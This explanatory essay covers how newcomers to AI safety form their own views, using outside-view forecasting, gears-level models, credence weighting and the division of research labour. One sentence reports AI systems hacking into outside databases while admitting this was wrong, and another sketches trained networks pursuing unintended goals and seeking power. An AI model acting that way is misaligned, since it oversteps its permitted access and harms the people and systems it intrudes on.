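# Forming an inside view on AI risk: gears-level models, deference and confidence

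## What do "inside view", "gears-level model" and "deference" mean?

People who work on AI risk use "inside view" to mean a person's own model of a question, together with an argument from that model to a conclusion. They usually contrast it with deference, which means believing something because other people believe it. Newcomers to AI safety often hear that they should form an inside view before they choose what to work on. Whether that is good advice, and how to follow it, depends on what several loosely used terms mean.

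Neel Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), recalled that the advice nearly drove him out of the field. He took it to mean that, before he graduated, he had to work out for himself whether AI safety was a real problem and which line of research was best, and that working on something because clever people endorsed it was low-status. Those people also contradicted one another, and he had a safe alternative in quantitative finance, which he knew he would enjoy. A year of three internships got him unstuck. They were at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and he could still return to finance if they went badly. A researcher at OpenAI told Nanda that he, too, had started without clear views and had formed them over time. Nanda then joined the AI company Anthropic to work on interpretability, the study of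 what happens inside neural networks, without being sure that it was his best option. After more than a year of full-time research, he still described himself as very confused and still deferred to others on parts of the case.

His difficulty had a good deal to do with the subject. Alignment research, the core of AI safety, is the attempt to build AI systems that do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Researchers can test some of its claims by training a network and measuring how it behaves, but they can't test the largest claims this way. Nobody has watched a system far beyond human ability escape control permanently, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to check the forecast. Lesser incidents give partial evidence. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), the blogger Liam Robins lowered his credence (the probability he gives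 to a claim) that intelligence brings moral goodness, from 30% to 15%, partly because AI systems had hacked into outside databases while admitting that this was wrong. But getting from such an incident to extinction takes several more steps of argument. Nanda suggests asking of any field whether its members would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians learn whether a proof works, and he doubts that moral philosophers get comparable feedback. He rates the question of whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) threatens humanity's existence as much harder than most doctoral topics.

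### Two senses of "inside view"

The phrase "inside view" came from research on forecasting, where it meant something else. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993) used it for a prediction anchored on the plans and scenarios of the case at hand. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and looking at how similar cases turned out.

Kahneman, a psychologist, drew the distinction from an embarrassing experience of his own, which he recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from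 one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that all the others he could think of had taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared in skills and resources, Fox rated it slightly below average.

Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, but his estimate still fell within the range of the others. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no one ever used the textbook. The 1993 version of the story, quoted in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, adds that the people in the room had professional expertise in the logic of forecasting. None of them disputed that Fox's figures were relevant, but they stopped discussing them.

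Kahneman says the team members erred because they extrapolated from the first chapters, which were easier than the rest and which they wrote when their commitment was probably at its peak. They also made no allowance for divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Each such event was too unlikely to plan for, but in a large project at least one was likely to happen. LessWrong's *Outside view* gives a similar example of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline on average, but finished one day before it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this one case a fluke and does not treat the eight years as proof. He argues on general grounds that a well-chosen set of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster can adjust from there.

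In AI safety, the distinction is between one's own model and other people's beliefs. Nanda warns readers about this change in meaning because the terms' reputations change with it. Forecasters usually rank the outside view above the inside view, while the "rationality community", the circle around LessWrong where much early discussion of AI risk took place, tends to admire inside views and look down on outside ones. A view can be outside in one sense and inside in the other. Someone who estimates when AGI will arrive by looking up how long earlier technologies took has used an outside view in Kahneman's sense but formed an inside view in Nanda's, because they didn't rely on anyone else's opinion about AGI. Someone who repeats the date from a trusted colleague's detailed simulation has done the reverse. So Kahneman's evidence against planning from the details of a case is not evidence that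 deferring is better than thinking for oneself.

### Kokotajlo's case against the words

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), argued that the damage had gone further and that people should give up both phrases. Someone had told him that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid climb of AI past human ability) must rely on outside-view considerations, because no one has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, since a record of past takeoffs is what would make an outside view useful.

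He then listed what people had meant by each term, based on his memories of hundreds of conversations. They had used "outside view" for forecasting from a reference class (a set of similar past cases), extending a trend, averaging several methods, adjusting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, citing surveys of experts, and remarking that the whole thing sounds like science fiction. They had used "inside view" for detailed causal models, models of any kind, vivid imagining and professional experience. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when transformative AI might arrive appeared on both lists. Deference did too, because people counted trust in a large crowd as an outside view and trust in a few chosen individuals as an inside view. By Nanda's definition, neither kind of trust would be an inside view.

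Kokotajlo objects to the term "outside view" partly because listeners can no longer tell what the speaker has done. Someone who says "On the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset or only a feeling that the idea is weird. He also thinks that reference classes earned a good reputation in forecasting research, and that people now extend it to everything else on the list without justification. For example, people who suspect that their circle is biased towards early dates for AGI may move their own date back by a few years. They choose the size of that correction by intuition, but the research supported using reference classes to correct biases. He roughly guesses that only a fifth of uses of the term still involved a reference class. He also objects to blending outside-view and inside-view numbers with weights chosen by feel, which he once did himself, and says the forecasting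 tournaments did not teach this. He doesn't object to the methods on the list, but wants people to say "reference class", "trend", "deference" or "wild guess" when that is what they mean.

A later reviewer on the same page agreed that the phrase can hide important differences but rejected the ban, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and nobody proposes dropping those words. Another reader still found the two lists useful as they stood, because the methods on the outside list are used to find patterns and those on the inside list to find mechanisms. Kokotajlo replied that the milder advice, to stop and say which method one means, was very sensible, though he stood by the stronger version. Both sides relied on their memories of past conversations. Saying which method one means takes only a few words and is enough to remove the confusion Kokotajlo describes.

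### Models with gears

The first item on Kokotajlo's inside list is "having a gears-level model", which he distinguishes from "having any model at all". The LessWrong writer Valentine introduced the term in *Gears in understanding* for a model whose variables tightly determine one another. According to LessWrong's *Gears-Level*, it should be hard to imagine one variable being different while all the others stay the same. This is one of several tests Valentine offered. The term comes from the example of a row of interlocking gears, which turn alternately clockwise and counterclockwise. A person who can see most of the row can work out which way a hidden gear turns, and cannot coherently imagine that gear reversing while the others turn as before.

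Valentine was describing a feature of models themselves, separate from the things they model, so a gears-level model can be false. Similarly, a road map can be crisp, or smudged and hard to use, whether or not the roads on it exist.

### One claim, two numbers

Someone who has both their own model and a belief about other people's competence may need two credences for one claim. An independent impression is what someone would believe from their own evidence and models, ignoring whether others agree. An all-things-considered view also takes others' opinions into account. According to *Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the search for a name began in 2008, when a blog commenter, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for what each person thinks before factoring in everyone else's views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed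 "independent impression". Gregory Lewis later arrived at the same distinction and wrote of credence "by my lights" and credence "all things considered".

Robins supplies a worked case. His claim is that advanced AI will bring about human doom, and his own chain of reasoning gives it 42.22%. He then looked at superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. In a 2026 survey their median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. Robins gave them a weight of 60% and himself 40%:

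0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 = 17.42

So one man can hold 42.22% as his independent impression and 17.42% as his all-things-considered view without contradiction. He admits that the weight he gives the superforecasters is largely arbitrary. The 80% he gave them a year earlier would have lowered his current all-things-considered view to about 9%. The two decimal places come only from the arithmetic. He says he is not especially confident in the number and has wide error bars in both directions.

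Keeping the figures separate also shows why an estimate changed. A year earlier, Robins had published 37.5% for his own reasoning and 3.38% overall. The estimate from his own reasoning had since moved by less than five points, while the overall figure had grown fivefold, mainly because he had decided that his earlier discounts were a mistake. One discount was based on the superforecasters' views and another on the apparent calm of AI developers and officials. A third did not involve deference and was based on a reference class, the long record of failed prophecies of doom. A reader who saw only the two overall figures might think the evidence about AI had become far more alarming within the year.

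### Three things people call deference

"Deference" can mean three different things, as a commenter pointed out under the post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). A person may adopt someone else's credence outright, shift their own credence towards it, or treat the other person's opinion as evidence for or against the claim. Robins did the second, moving part of the way towards the superforecasters.

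The results can point in opposite directions. Suppose someone starts at 90% on a claim and learns that an expert gives it 70%. Adopting the expert's credence takes them down to 70%, and moving towards it might leave them at 80%. But the expert also thinks the claim is more likely true than false, and if that counts as fresh evidence, the person's confidence should go up. The commenter cites a rule that people who have seen no other evidence on the question should multiply their own odds by the expert's. Here, 9 to 1 times 7 to 3 gives 21 to 1, or about 95%. The rule makes sense only if the expert's opinion rests on something that hasn't already shaped one's own; otherwise the same information counts twice. Robins could describe any of three results as deferring to the superforecasters: the 0.88% he would get by adopting their view, the 17.42% he reached by compromise, or the roughly 0.6%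 he would get by applying the rule mechanically, which is lower than both his own number and theirs.

Being persuaded by an argument is not deference in any of these senses. Someone who hears a colleague's reasons, understands them and finds them good has changed their independent impression. In practice, persuasion and deference can be hard to tell apart. Another commenter on the same post warned that a listener who hears "AI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker, who has also chosen which reasons to mention. The EA Forum entry records a related worry that the economist Robin Hanson raised in 2009. If one person recently looked something up in an encyclopedia and another dimly remembers doing so long ago, it is unclear which of them has an independent impression.

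Nanda accepts that there is no sharp division, and illustrates this with his own beliefs. He began with something like "AGI seems scary because intelligence is important and smart people think this matters". Later he could explain why AGI might be dangerous. Training adjusts a neural network step by step until it scores well, which may produce a network that pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained for. Such a system might then have reason to seek power. This explanation is far more detailed, but Nanda says he still takes on trust that AGI will come at all, that it will come from deep learning, that networks with goals of their own will arise, and that they would have an incentive to seek power.

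### Sure, inspectable and right

How sure a person is, how well others can inspect the person's reasons, and whether the conclusion is true are separate properties. Explaining the reasons does not make them correct, and people who are sure may or may not tend to be right. Only a record of outcomes can show how well calibrated they are, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

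Kahneman's curriculum team made a forecast that was confident and easy to inspect, but wrong by a factor of about four. By Kahneman's account, its members had never considered the possibility of failing. Anyone could have checked their reasoning, since they knew how many chapters they planned and how long the first two had taken. Fox's figures were close to the truth, although they came from his memory of a few other teams. He had no account of why those teams had been so slow, and he had not thought to apply the figures until Kahneman asked. An outsider who judged the two forecasts by how clearly the forecasters could explain them might well have picked the two-year plan. Because that plan was explicit, Kahneman could later identify the step that failed, the assumption that later chapters would go like the early ones, but by then it was too late to help the team.

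## What can a gears-level model do that a bare conclusion cannot?

Kahneman could find the step that had misled his team because their plan was laid out in steps. Someone who holds only a conclusion, such as a date for AGI, may learn that it was wrong but has no steps to check for the mistake. A gears-level model provides those steps, and it also helps when other people disagree with them. Valentine made both claims in *Gears in understanding* (2017), using the examples of a box of gears and a man called Joe.

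### Opening the box

An opaque box has one gear sticking out on the left and another on the right. Someone turns the left gear counterclockwise, and an observer outside can't tell which way the right gear will turn. Joe looks inside and says the right gear will turn clockwise. His report is evidence because he is more likely to say "clockwise" if it's true, and the evidence gets stronger as more people look inside and say the same.

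Then the lid comes off and the observer sees the whole row. Each gear turns the opposite way from the one before it, and following them from left to right shows that the last gear should turn counterclockwise. Either Joe is wrong, or the gears don't work the way they appear to.

Valentine has three tests for how gears-level a model is, and the observer's model does badly on all three until the lid comes off. One test is how much else would follow if the model were false. With the lid on, an observer who guesses the wrong direction learns at most whether the number of gears is odd or even, and only if the mechanism is simple. With the lid off, a wrong prediction means that a particular part of the row is not as it looked; perhaps the second gear sits on a vertical track and slides upward instead of rotating.

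Another test, mentioned earlier, is whether one variable could change on its own. An observer could suppose this of the right gear with the lid on, but not with it off. Valentine also asks whether someone who forgot a value could work it out again. An observer who forgets Joe's answer has to go back to Joe, but one who has seen the gears can work it out by tracing them again.

In the comments under his post, Valentine used nonsense words to show what we can learn from a failed prediction. Suppose someone claims that all blergs are fizzles, and we find a blerg that isn't. We learn only that the claim is false. Now suppose the person had also explained that all blergs eat snargles, and that anything that eats snargles becomes a fizzle. The same discovery now also shows that some blergs don't eat snargles or that some snargle-eaters don't become fizzles.

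Nanda's two versions of his worry about AGI differ in what he could learn if developers built many highly capable systems and none sought power despite having the chance. If he had believed in the danger only because smart people did, he would learn that they can be wrong about it. With his later explanation, he could ask whether training had produced the intended goals after all, or whether systems with other goals had no use for power. Researchers could study those two questions separately.

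### Carrying the 1

Valentine's other main example is the sum 25 + 18. Five and eight make thirteen, so a pupil writes 3, carries the 1, and gets 43. Many pupils do this correctly without knowing what the 1 stands for. They are deferring to their teacher, who told them to carry it.

Pupils who understand why they carry the 1 in addition and pupils who merely follow the rule write the same answers, so marking their homework won't tell them apart. They differ when something goes wrong. Suppose a pupil adds 25 and 18 on paper and gets 43, then counts out 25 tokens and another 18, counts the whole pile, and gets a different number. A pupil who only trusts the teacher can conclude only that the method doesn't work for tokens. Valentine, who understands the method, would be sure that he had made a mistake in the sum or the counting. The pupil who trusts the teacher can also imagine a world in which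 nobody carries the 1 and the answers still come out right. If that pupil forgot the rule, they couldn't work it out again, whereas someone who knows that the 1 is a ten would notice a spare ten and look for somewhere to put it.

The teacher is right, of course, and a pupil who defers to her gets every ordinary sum right.

If a person can imagine an outcome, their model doesn't rule it out, but the outcome may still be impossible. Valentine says that most people can easily picture a spinning gyroscope, hung from one end, simply falling in a world with our physics. Newton's laws rule this out. People can picture it because their model of rotation is missing parts.

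### How many Joes outweigh a look inside?

Valentine points out that the observer's model and Joe's report can't both be right, however many people agree with Joe. He calls this logic "immune to social pressure". He is correct, but the logic shows only that somebody has made a mistake. To decide who, the observer has to weigh the evidence for the model against the evidence from Joe and the people who agree with him.

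*Gears in understanding* gives no figures for this, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the odds start even, and each Joe inspects the box independently and is right 80% of the time. Each report of "clockwise" then multiplies the odds for clockwise by 80/20, or 4, so three reports make them 64 to 1. The observer then looks inside and sees a row that points to counterclockwise. If the observer reads rows like this correctly 99 times in 100, the look favours counterclockwise by 99 to 1. The combined odds are 99 to 64 for counterclockwise, or a probability of about 61%. A fourth Joe reporting "clockwise" would make clockwise the more likely answer.

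| Independent Joes who say "clockwise" | Odds for clockwise from the Joes alone | Chance of counterclockwise after the look inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 28% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 9% |

Much depends on whether the observer really is right 99 times in 100. If the observer feels that sure but misreads one row in ten, the evidence is only 9 to 1, and two Joes are enough to outweigh it. This is an easy mistake to make, because people often overrate their understanding of everyday mechanisms until they have to explain them.

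In the comments, Valentine agreed that defying more people takes more evidence. He also claimed that strong evidence for one's own model soon outweighs what Joe says, even when thousands of friends agree with him. That can't be right if the friends are independent and as reliable as in this example. Ten of them would give odds of more than a million to one, and the odds from a thousand would have about 600 digits, which no inspection of a box could outweigh. Valentine's claim is plausible if the thousands all looked through the same small hole, or if most of them were repeating what the first Joe told them.

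Seeing inside the box does let the observer continue the argument. Valentine lists three explanations for Joe's answer: Joe has a different mechanism in mind, he has only a vague idea and perhaps miscounted the gears, or he is lying. The observer can ask him, and if Joe says that the second gear is on a vertical track, they can both look at that gear. Suppose the observer tugs at every gear and finds them all fixed on their axles, and that this result is ten times as likely if the right answer is counterclockwise. Against four Joes, the odds become 990 to 256 for counterclockwise, or about 79%.

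Valentine thinks checking the model this way brings people closer to the truth than collecting more opinions. In this example, the check is worth less than two more independent Joes, so the better choice depends on which is easier to get. In many real disputes, people have already heard most of the opinions, and few of them are independent.

Valentine says he had the idea after reading a draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written a long Harry Potter fan fiction. As Valentine remembers the draft, people had told Yudkowsky that most fan fiction fails, that he had no reputation in the genre and that he hadn't read all the original books. Yudkowsky thought he understood what draws readers in and why they recommend a story, and his became a success. Valentine then asked what kind of understanding lets people resist a crowd when it is wrong but not when it is right. The calculation suggests that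 their resistance should depend on how often they have been right about such mechanisms before, and one successful story is only limited evidence of that.

### Predicting what is inside

John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, defined the idea more sharply in *Gears vs Behavior* (2019). He imagines a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of measurements. The winning program is extremely accurate, but it does not show what is in the box. A box with three gears and a box with five can behave identically from outside, so the program does not distinguish between them.

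For Wentworth, a gears-level model makes predictions about a system's internals that could turn out to be false, separately from its predictions about outward behaviour. His example is a box of gears with a crank that turns a wheel. A model could predict every turn of the wheel correctly and still be wrong about the gears inside. He gives several reasons to want a gears-level model even if one cares only about the wheel. Looking at the gears provides more evidence when measurements are scarce. If someone attaches a motor and turns the crank faster than any hand could, a model based only on the wheel's past behaviour would be untested at those speeds. And if the box has a switch that disconnects the gears, which nobody has ever thrown, someone who knows the parts can look at what the switch does.

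His historical example is the Phillips curve. In almost a century of economic data, Phillips found that unemployment was low when inflation was high. It seemed that governments could keep unemployment down by keeping inflation up. Central banks pursued more inflation, but people began to expect it, and for several years in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high.

Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted this breakdown. Each had published a model built from individual people's expectations and decisions, and in both models the old relationship failed once people expected the extra inflation. This is a good example, but Wentworth chose it knowing how it ended. To show that models with gears usually do better when conditions change, he would also have to count the economists whose detailed models failed.

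People can sometimes infer an object's parts from its behaviour alone if they know roughly how it was made. In the 19th century the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases. A table of how often each face came up would describe those biases without explaining them. Wentworth reports that Jaynes, in a 1979 paper, started from how dice are made. The last cut is the hardest to get even, and the hollowed-out pips make some faces slightly lighter. Jaynes concluded that the white die was a little shorter between the 3 and the 4 than along its other two axes, which someone could check with callipers if Wolf's dice were found.

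Wentworth accepts that a black box can predict very well when data are abundant and the system stays the same. The largest claims about AI risk meet neither condition, since they concern systems more capable than any observed so far. That is a reason to want a gears-level model, but it also makes the model harder to check, because researchers can inspect only the networks that exist today.

### Paying for the gears

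In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019), Wentworth uses a maze to show when a gears-level model is worth the effort of building. People usually solve a maze by trying a path and backing out of dead ends. They could instead look for a long chain of walls with a single opening, since the shortest path between two points on opposite sides must go through that gap. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, so it's only worthwhile for someone who needs many routes through the same maze and can use the chain each time.

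Suppose that finding a route by trial and error takes ten minutes, that finding the chain takes thirty, and that each route then takes four. The chain saves six minutes a route, so after five routes it has made up for the time spent finding it, and every later route is a gain. The chain stops being useful if someone knocks another hole in the wall, so Wentworth's claim that such knowledge is useful forever is too strong. A model of AI risk based on how companies train their systems today could likewise go out of date when they change their methods.

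Wentworth also cites an experiment in which people moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. They found good settings by trial and error, but got little better at predicting how other settings would perform. He takes this as a case of improvement without insight. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on that reading. In its version of the experiment, 90 participants worked in chains of five, and each person passed on settings and a short written theory to the next. The theories improved over the first four positions in the chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels.

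Scores on the prediction test, in which participants picked the faster of two wheels, did not correlate with the speed of the wheels they had built or the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed because it asked participants to compare wheels when they had practised building them. Participants may therefore have understood more than their scores suggested. The maze example illustrates Wentworth's point about effort without relying on the wheel experiments.

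### The cooks who couldn't explain

Manioc, or cassava, is a root crop that contains cyanide. Indigenous South Americans prepared it with elaborate, slow steps that had no obvious purpose. In the account Wentworth quotes, the Portuguese took the plant to Africa without those steps. People who ate too much of it over the years fell ill, and the illness was hard to trace to the food. The original cooks might not have been able to give a good reason for the steps.

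The cooks were still right to take the extra steps. Boiling, baking or frying fresh cassava roots usually leaves at least half of the cyanide in them, according to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*. Traditional fermentation removes more than 90% of the root's capacity to release cyanide, according to *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots*. Dropping the extra steps because the cooks couldn't justify them would have been dangerous. A conclusion may rest on a great deal of experience even if it comes without reasons.

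Wentworth thinks people still need the chemistry even though they have the tradition. Knowing about the cyanide lets them test a new recipe, check a particular dish or breed a safer plant, which the tradition didn't equip them to do. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes a similar point about copied techniques in general. They keep working while circumstances stay the same, but someone who has to adapt one, perhaps because the usual materials have run out, often needs to know why it worked.

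### Doubts about the idea

A reader told Valentine that he still didn't know what "gears" meant, even after a workshop at CFAR, the rationality-training organisation where Valentine and his colleagues used the term. The reader suggested that it might refer to how precisely a model predicts an outcome or how many of the causal steps it includes, among other possibilities. Valentine answered that he was confused too and had no precise definition. He had noticed that his three tests separate clear examples from clear counterexamples, but he couldn't say why. He was wary of defining gears in terms of causes, because "the teacher said so" is also a causal account of why a pupil carries the 1. Wentworth's definition helps with gearboxes and economies, but it is less obvious how to apply it to addition, which has no internal parts to inspect.

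Others object that every model eventually relies on something unexplained. Even when we can see inside a gearbox, we take for granted that metal teeth push one another instead of passing through. Another commenter gave an example from addition. "You're adding ones and tens separately" is only the start of a proof that carrying works. The full proof treats a number as a pair (a, b), meaning 10a + b, so 25 + 18 becomes (2, 5) + (1, 8) = (3, 13). Taking ten from the second place and adding one to the first doesn't change the number, so (3, 13) equals (4, 3), or 43. Two single digits add up to 18 at most, so nobody has to carry more than 1. The commenter suspected that most people who accept the short explanation couldn't produce this proof.

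Wentworth replies that a model has gears as soon as it divides a system into parts, even if the parts remain unexplained. Knowing about the gap in the maze is useful even to someone who knows nothing else about either half. Valentine treats having gears as a matter of degree, and says that most models never connect all the way down to physics. He considers it dangerous not to notice where the gears stop. To keep track of this when explaining mathematics, one of his readers said "magic" for a step he was choosing to skip and "dark magic" for one he couldn't prove himself.

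The third doubt is whether gears are worth the effort. In *When Gears Go Wrong*, a short talk to LessWrong readers, mr-hire said that he tries to build deep models only of his main field and the most important problems he is working on, which were business and procrastination. Elsewhere he considers a gears-level model a waste. He would instead learn what kinds of problem a method takes and what kinds of answer it gives, which he thinks provides 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort. With game theory, for instance, he would learn to recognise problems it fits. He could then hire someone who knows the details, ask for advice, or learn only the part he needed.

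Two audience members objected. Ben Pace said that a few core ideas carry over between fields, so someone who took years to become a physicist might do good work in biology fairly soon afterwards. Phil Hazelden doubted that people who know only a field's inputs and outputs can tell whether it will help them. mr-hire granted that some models are useful so widely that they are worth learning in depth from the start, and that deeper knowledge has more uses, but he kept his rule of thumb. He had no measurements to support the 80 and 20 figures, and he said he was playing devil's advocate. When the AI researcher Daniel Filan asked how to test the idea, mr-hire suggested observing people who are good at solving problems. He said this would show that a method is common and effective, but not that it is the best.

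Under his advice, AI safety researchers would still need to build a gears-level model of the problem they work on, since that is one of the two places where he wants one. But a researcher who studies the inside of neural networks could take someone else's word on the supply of computer chips.

In a section titled "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness", Valentine writes that the most obvious other thing to want from a model is accuracy, which he had deliberately set aside for most of the post. His box example shows that a model can pass all three tests and still be inaccurate. An observer who assumes that every gear turns in place has a model that passes. But if the second gear is really on a vertical track, the left gear pushes it upward, it drags the near edge of the third gear up with it, and the last gear turns clockwise, as Joe said it would.

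## Why form your own view if the experts are more likely to be right?

A newcomer's gears-level model of AI risk can be detailed and still be wrong, and people who have studied the subject for years usually have better models. If the newcomer only wants the most accurate belief, adopting an expert's seems the obvious choice. Nanda largely accepts this. He gives four reasons for forming an inside view and finds accuracy the least persuasive.

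### Nanda's four reasons

The accuracy argument for forming your own view is that deferring goes wrong if you trust the wrong people, so working things out yourself is safer. Nanda replies that he doesn't find it hard to identify people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, and that he can average several of their views. For example, he hasn't thought much about biosecurity and happily defers to Gregory Lewis on it.

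Nanda later made the point with a thought experiment. Suppose someone lists five smart, high-status alignment researchers, picks one at random and believes everything that person believes. Nanda doesn't think this is a great method, but he predicts that it would track the truth better than the vast majority of inside views. An inside view feels like a plain description of the world to whoever holds it, he argues, yet many people hold inside views that contradict one another. He doesn't test the prediction, and testing it would be hard while most of the questions remain open.

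Independent thinking might still help the community, even if it makes the individual less accurate. A newcomer won't make exactly the same mistakes as the leading researchers, so they may notice an idea the researchers missed or a flaw in a popular argument. Independent thinking also helps prevent cascades, in which people mistake one another's borrowed opinions for independent evidence. Nanda thinks helping the community in this way is a sound reason but would give it at most 5% of his effort.

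Motivation matters most to him. He finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, though he adds that this is his own psychology and other people vary.

Nanda also thinks an inside view improves research. Researchers make many small decisions every day about what to try next and what to drop, and they make them better when they have their own sense of what is going on and why the work matters. This is as true in pure mathematics as in AI safety. But he warns that people can do good research in some areas of AI safety without making a catastrophe any less likely.

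### What Bob should do with Alice's answer

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected when Nanda later wrote that the obvious reason to form an inside view is to have truer beliefs. Shah thinks the reason is to do better research. He takes no side on whether deferring or thinking for oneself leads to more correct conclusions, because he considers the question mostly irrelevant to doing good research. The aim of research is to extend what people know, and someone could hold the most likely belief on every question without adding anything new.

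In his example, Alice is an expert in alignment and Bob wants to enter the field. Bob asks her what is most valuable to work on, and she answers, "probably robustness of neural networks", meaning roughly that networks should keep behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs. Her answer compresses a detailed model of how alignment could fail and a sketch of possible solutions into one phrase. If Bob starts a robustness project immediately, he will probably improve some kind of robustness that Alice didn't have in mind, and the improvement will be useless for alignment.

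Shah advises Bob to think first about how solving robustness would reduce the risk from AI. Bob may then conclude that a different topic is more valuable, such as impact regularisation (discouraging an AI system from having large effects on its surroundings). Shah says that if Bob had to bet on which of them was right, he should probably bet on Alice, because she has more experience. But Bob has to choose a project. Shah guesses that Bob has a 50% chance of making valuable progress on impact regularisation and a 1% chance on robustness, since he doesn't share Alice's understanding of it.

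Let R be the value of progress on robustness and I the value of progress on impact regularisation. Robustness is the better choice only if

0.01 × R > 0.50 × I, that is, R / I > 50

Shah doubts that progress on robustness is worth fifty times as much, so Bob should work on his own topic.

Bob can do better with his own topic even if the two topics differ in value by more than that and his is probably worthless. Suppose that only one of the topics can help at all, that success is worth the same whichever it is, and that Bob thinks Alice is 90% likely to be right about which one. If he works on robustness, his chance of doing something useful is 0.9 × 1%, or 0.9%. If he works on impact regularisation, it is 0.1 × 50%, or 5%. His own topic remains the better choice as long as he gives himself more than about a 2% chance of being right.

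The result depends heavily on the 1%, which is Shah's guess. If Bob had a 10% chance of useful progress on robustness, the break-even ratio would fall from 50 to 5. In the case where only one topic can help, he would then have a 9% chance of doing something useful by working on robustness, against 5% on his own topic. So the main question is how much less likely researchers are to make useful progress on an idea they don't understand.

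Shah makes an exception for mentorship. If Alice is available to guide Bob, he can carry out her agenda, and Shah thinks this would probably do more good directly than either of the other options. She can tell him which kind of robustness she meant and correct him when he drifts. Nanda similarly thinks that mentors lend a junior researcher their way of thinking until the researcher has absorbed it. He became much more effective at interpretability because he could ask Chris Olah, a colleague at Anthropic, questions.

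### Ten researchers who disagree

Nanda gives an example of why a researcher might work from a view that is unlikely to be right. If the world had ten good AI safety researchers who all believed different things, a newcomer with no way to choose between them should give each one's view a credence of 10%. But Nanda says the newcomer would get much more research done by picking one at random, fully adopting that person's views and working on their agenda. He thinks this has a much higher expected value, even if only one of the ten is right.

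This doesn't follow from the 10% alone. Splitting a ten-year career evenly between the ten agendas guarantees one year on the right one. Committing to a single agenda gives a one-in-ten chance of spending all ten years on the right one, which also averages one year. Committing is better if research takes a long time to learn. Suppose the first two years on any agenda produce nothing useful. Someone who splits their time then produces nothing useful in their whole career, while someone who commits has a one-in-ten chance of eight productive years, or 0.8 of a year on average.

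The newcomer's belief and work can reasonably differ because they serve different purposes. The 10% should guide decisions that depend on which researcher is right, such as whom to fund or when to change agenda. But someone designing an experiment needs one definite set of assumptions and can't work from the average of ten conflicting theories. Nanda does something like this himself, trying hard to form his own views but deferring a lot on big decisions. This becomes risky if a researcher spends years on an agenda and forgets having picked it at random.

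Whether newcomers defer also affects the field as a whole. Suppose there are ten research agendas, exactly one is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. If ten newcomers all defer to the same respected researcher, there is a 10% chance that any of them works on the right agenda. If each picks an agenda at random, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they coordinate and take one agenda each, one of them is certain to be working on the right one.

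### Dividing the work

Philosophers of science studied this problem long before people in AI safety did. Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. The evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the likelier theory, the whole profession switches theories as soon as the news arrives. Anyone directing the profession would want some chemists to respond more slowly. Kitcher's real-life example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents.

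Kitcher argues that a scientist who simply wants true beliefs has no reason to work on a theory that is probably false, unless they consider what everyone else is doing. This is his answer to the suggestion that every scientist could believe the likelier theory while a few worked on the other.

He gives the mathematics for a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and they all agree that X-rays are more promising. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance it would have with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on X-rays is

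n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ belongs to X-rays and p₂ to model-building. Take 20 chemists, with p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.2 (illustrative values). The formula gives 11.7, so about 12 should use X-rays and 8 should build models. With only three chemists, all of them should use X-rays.

Kitcher then supposes that each chemist wants to win a prize, which goes to someone picked at random from those who used the successful method. When a method is crowded, more people share its chance of winning, so some chemists move to the other one. With the same illustrative values, nobody gains by moving once 15 are using X-rays and 5 are building models.

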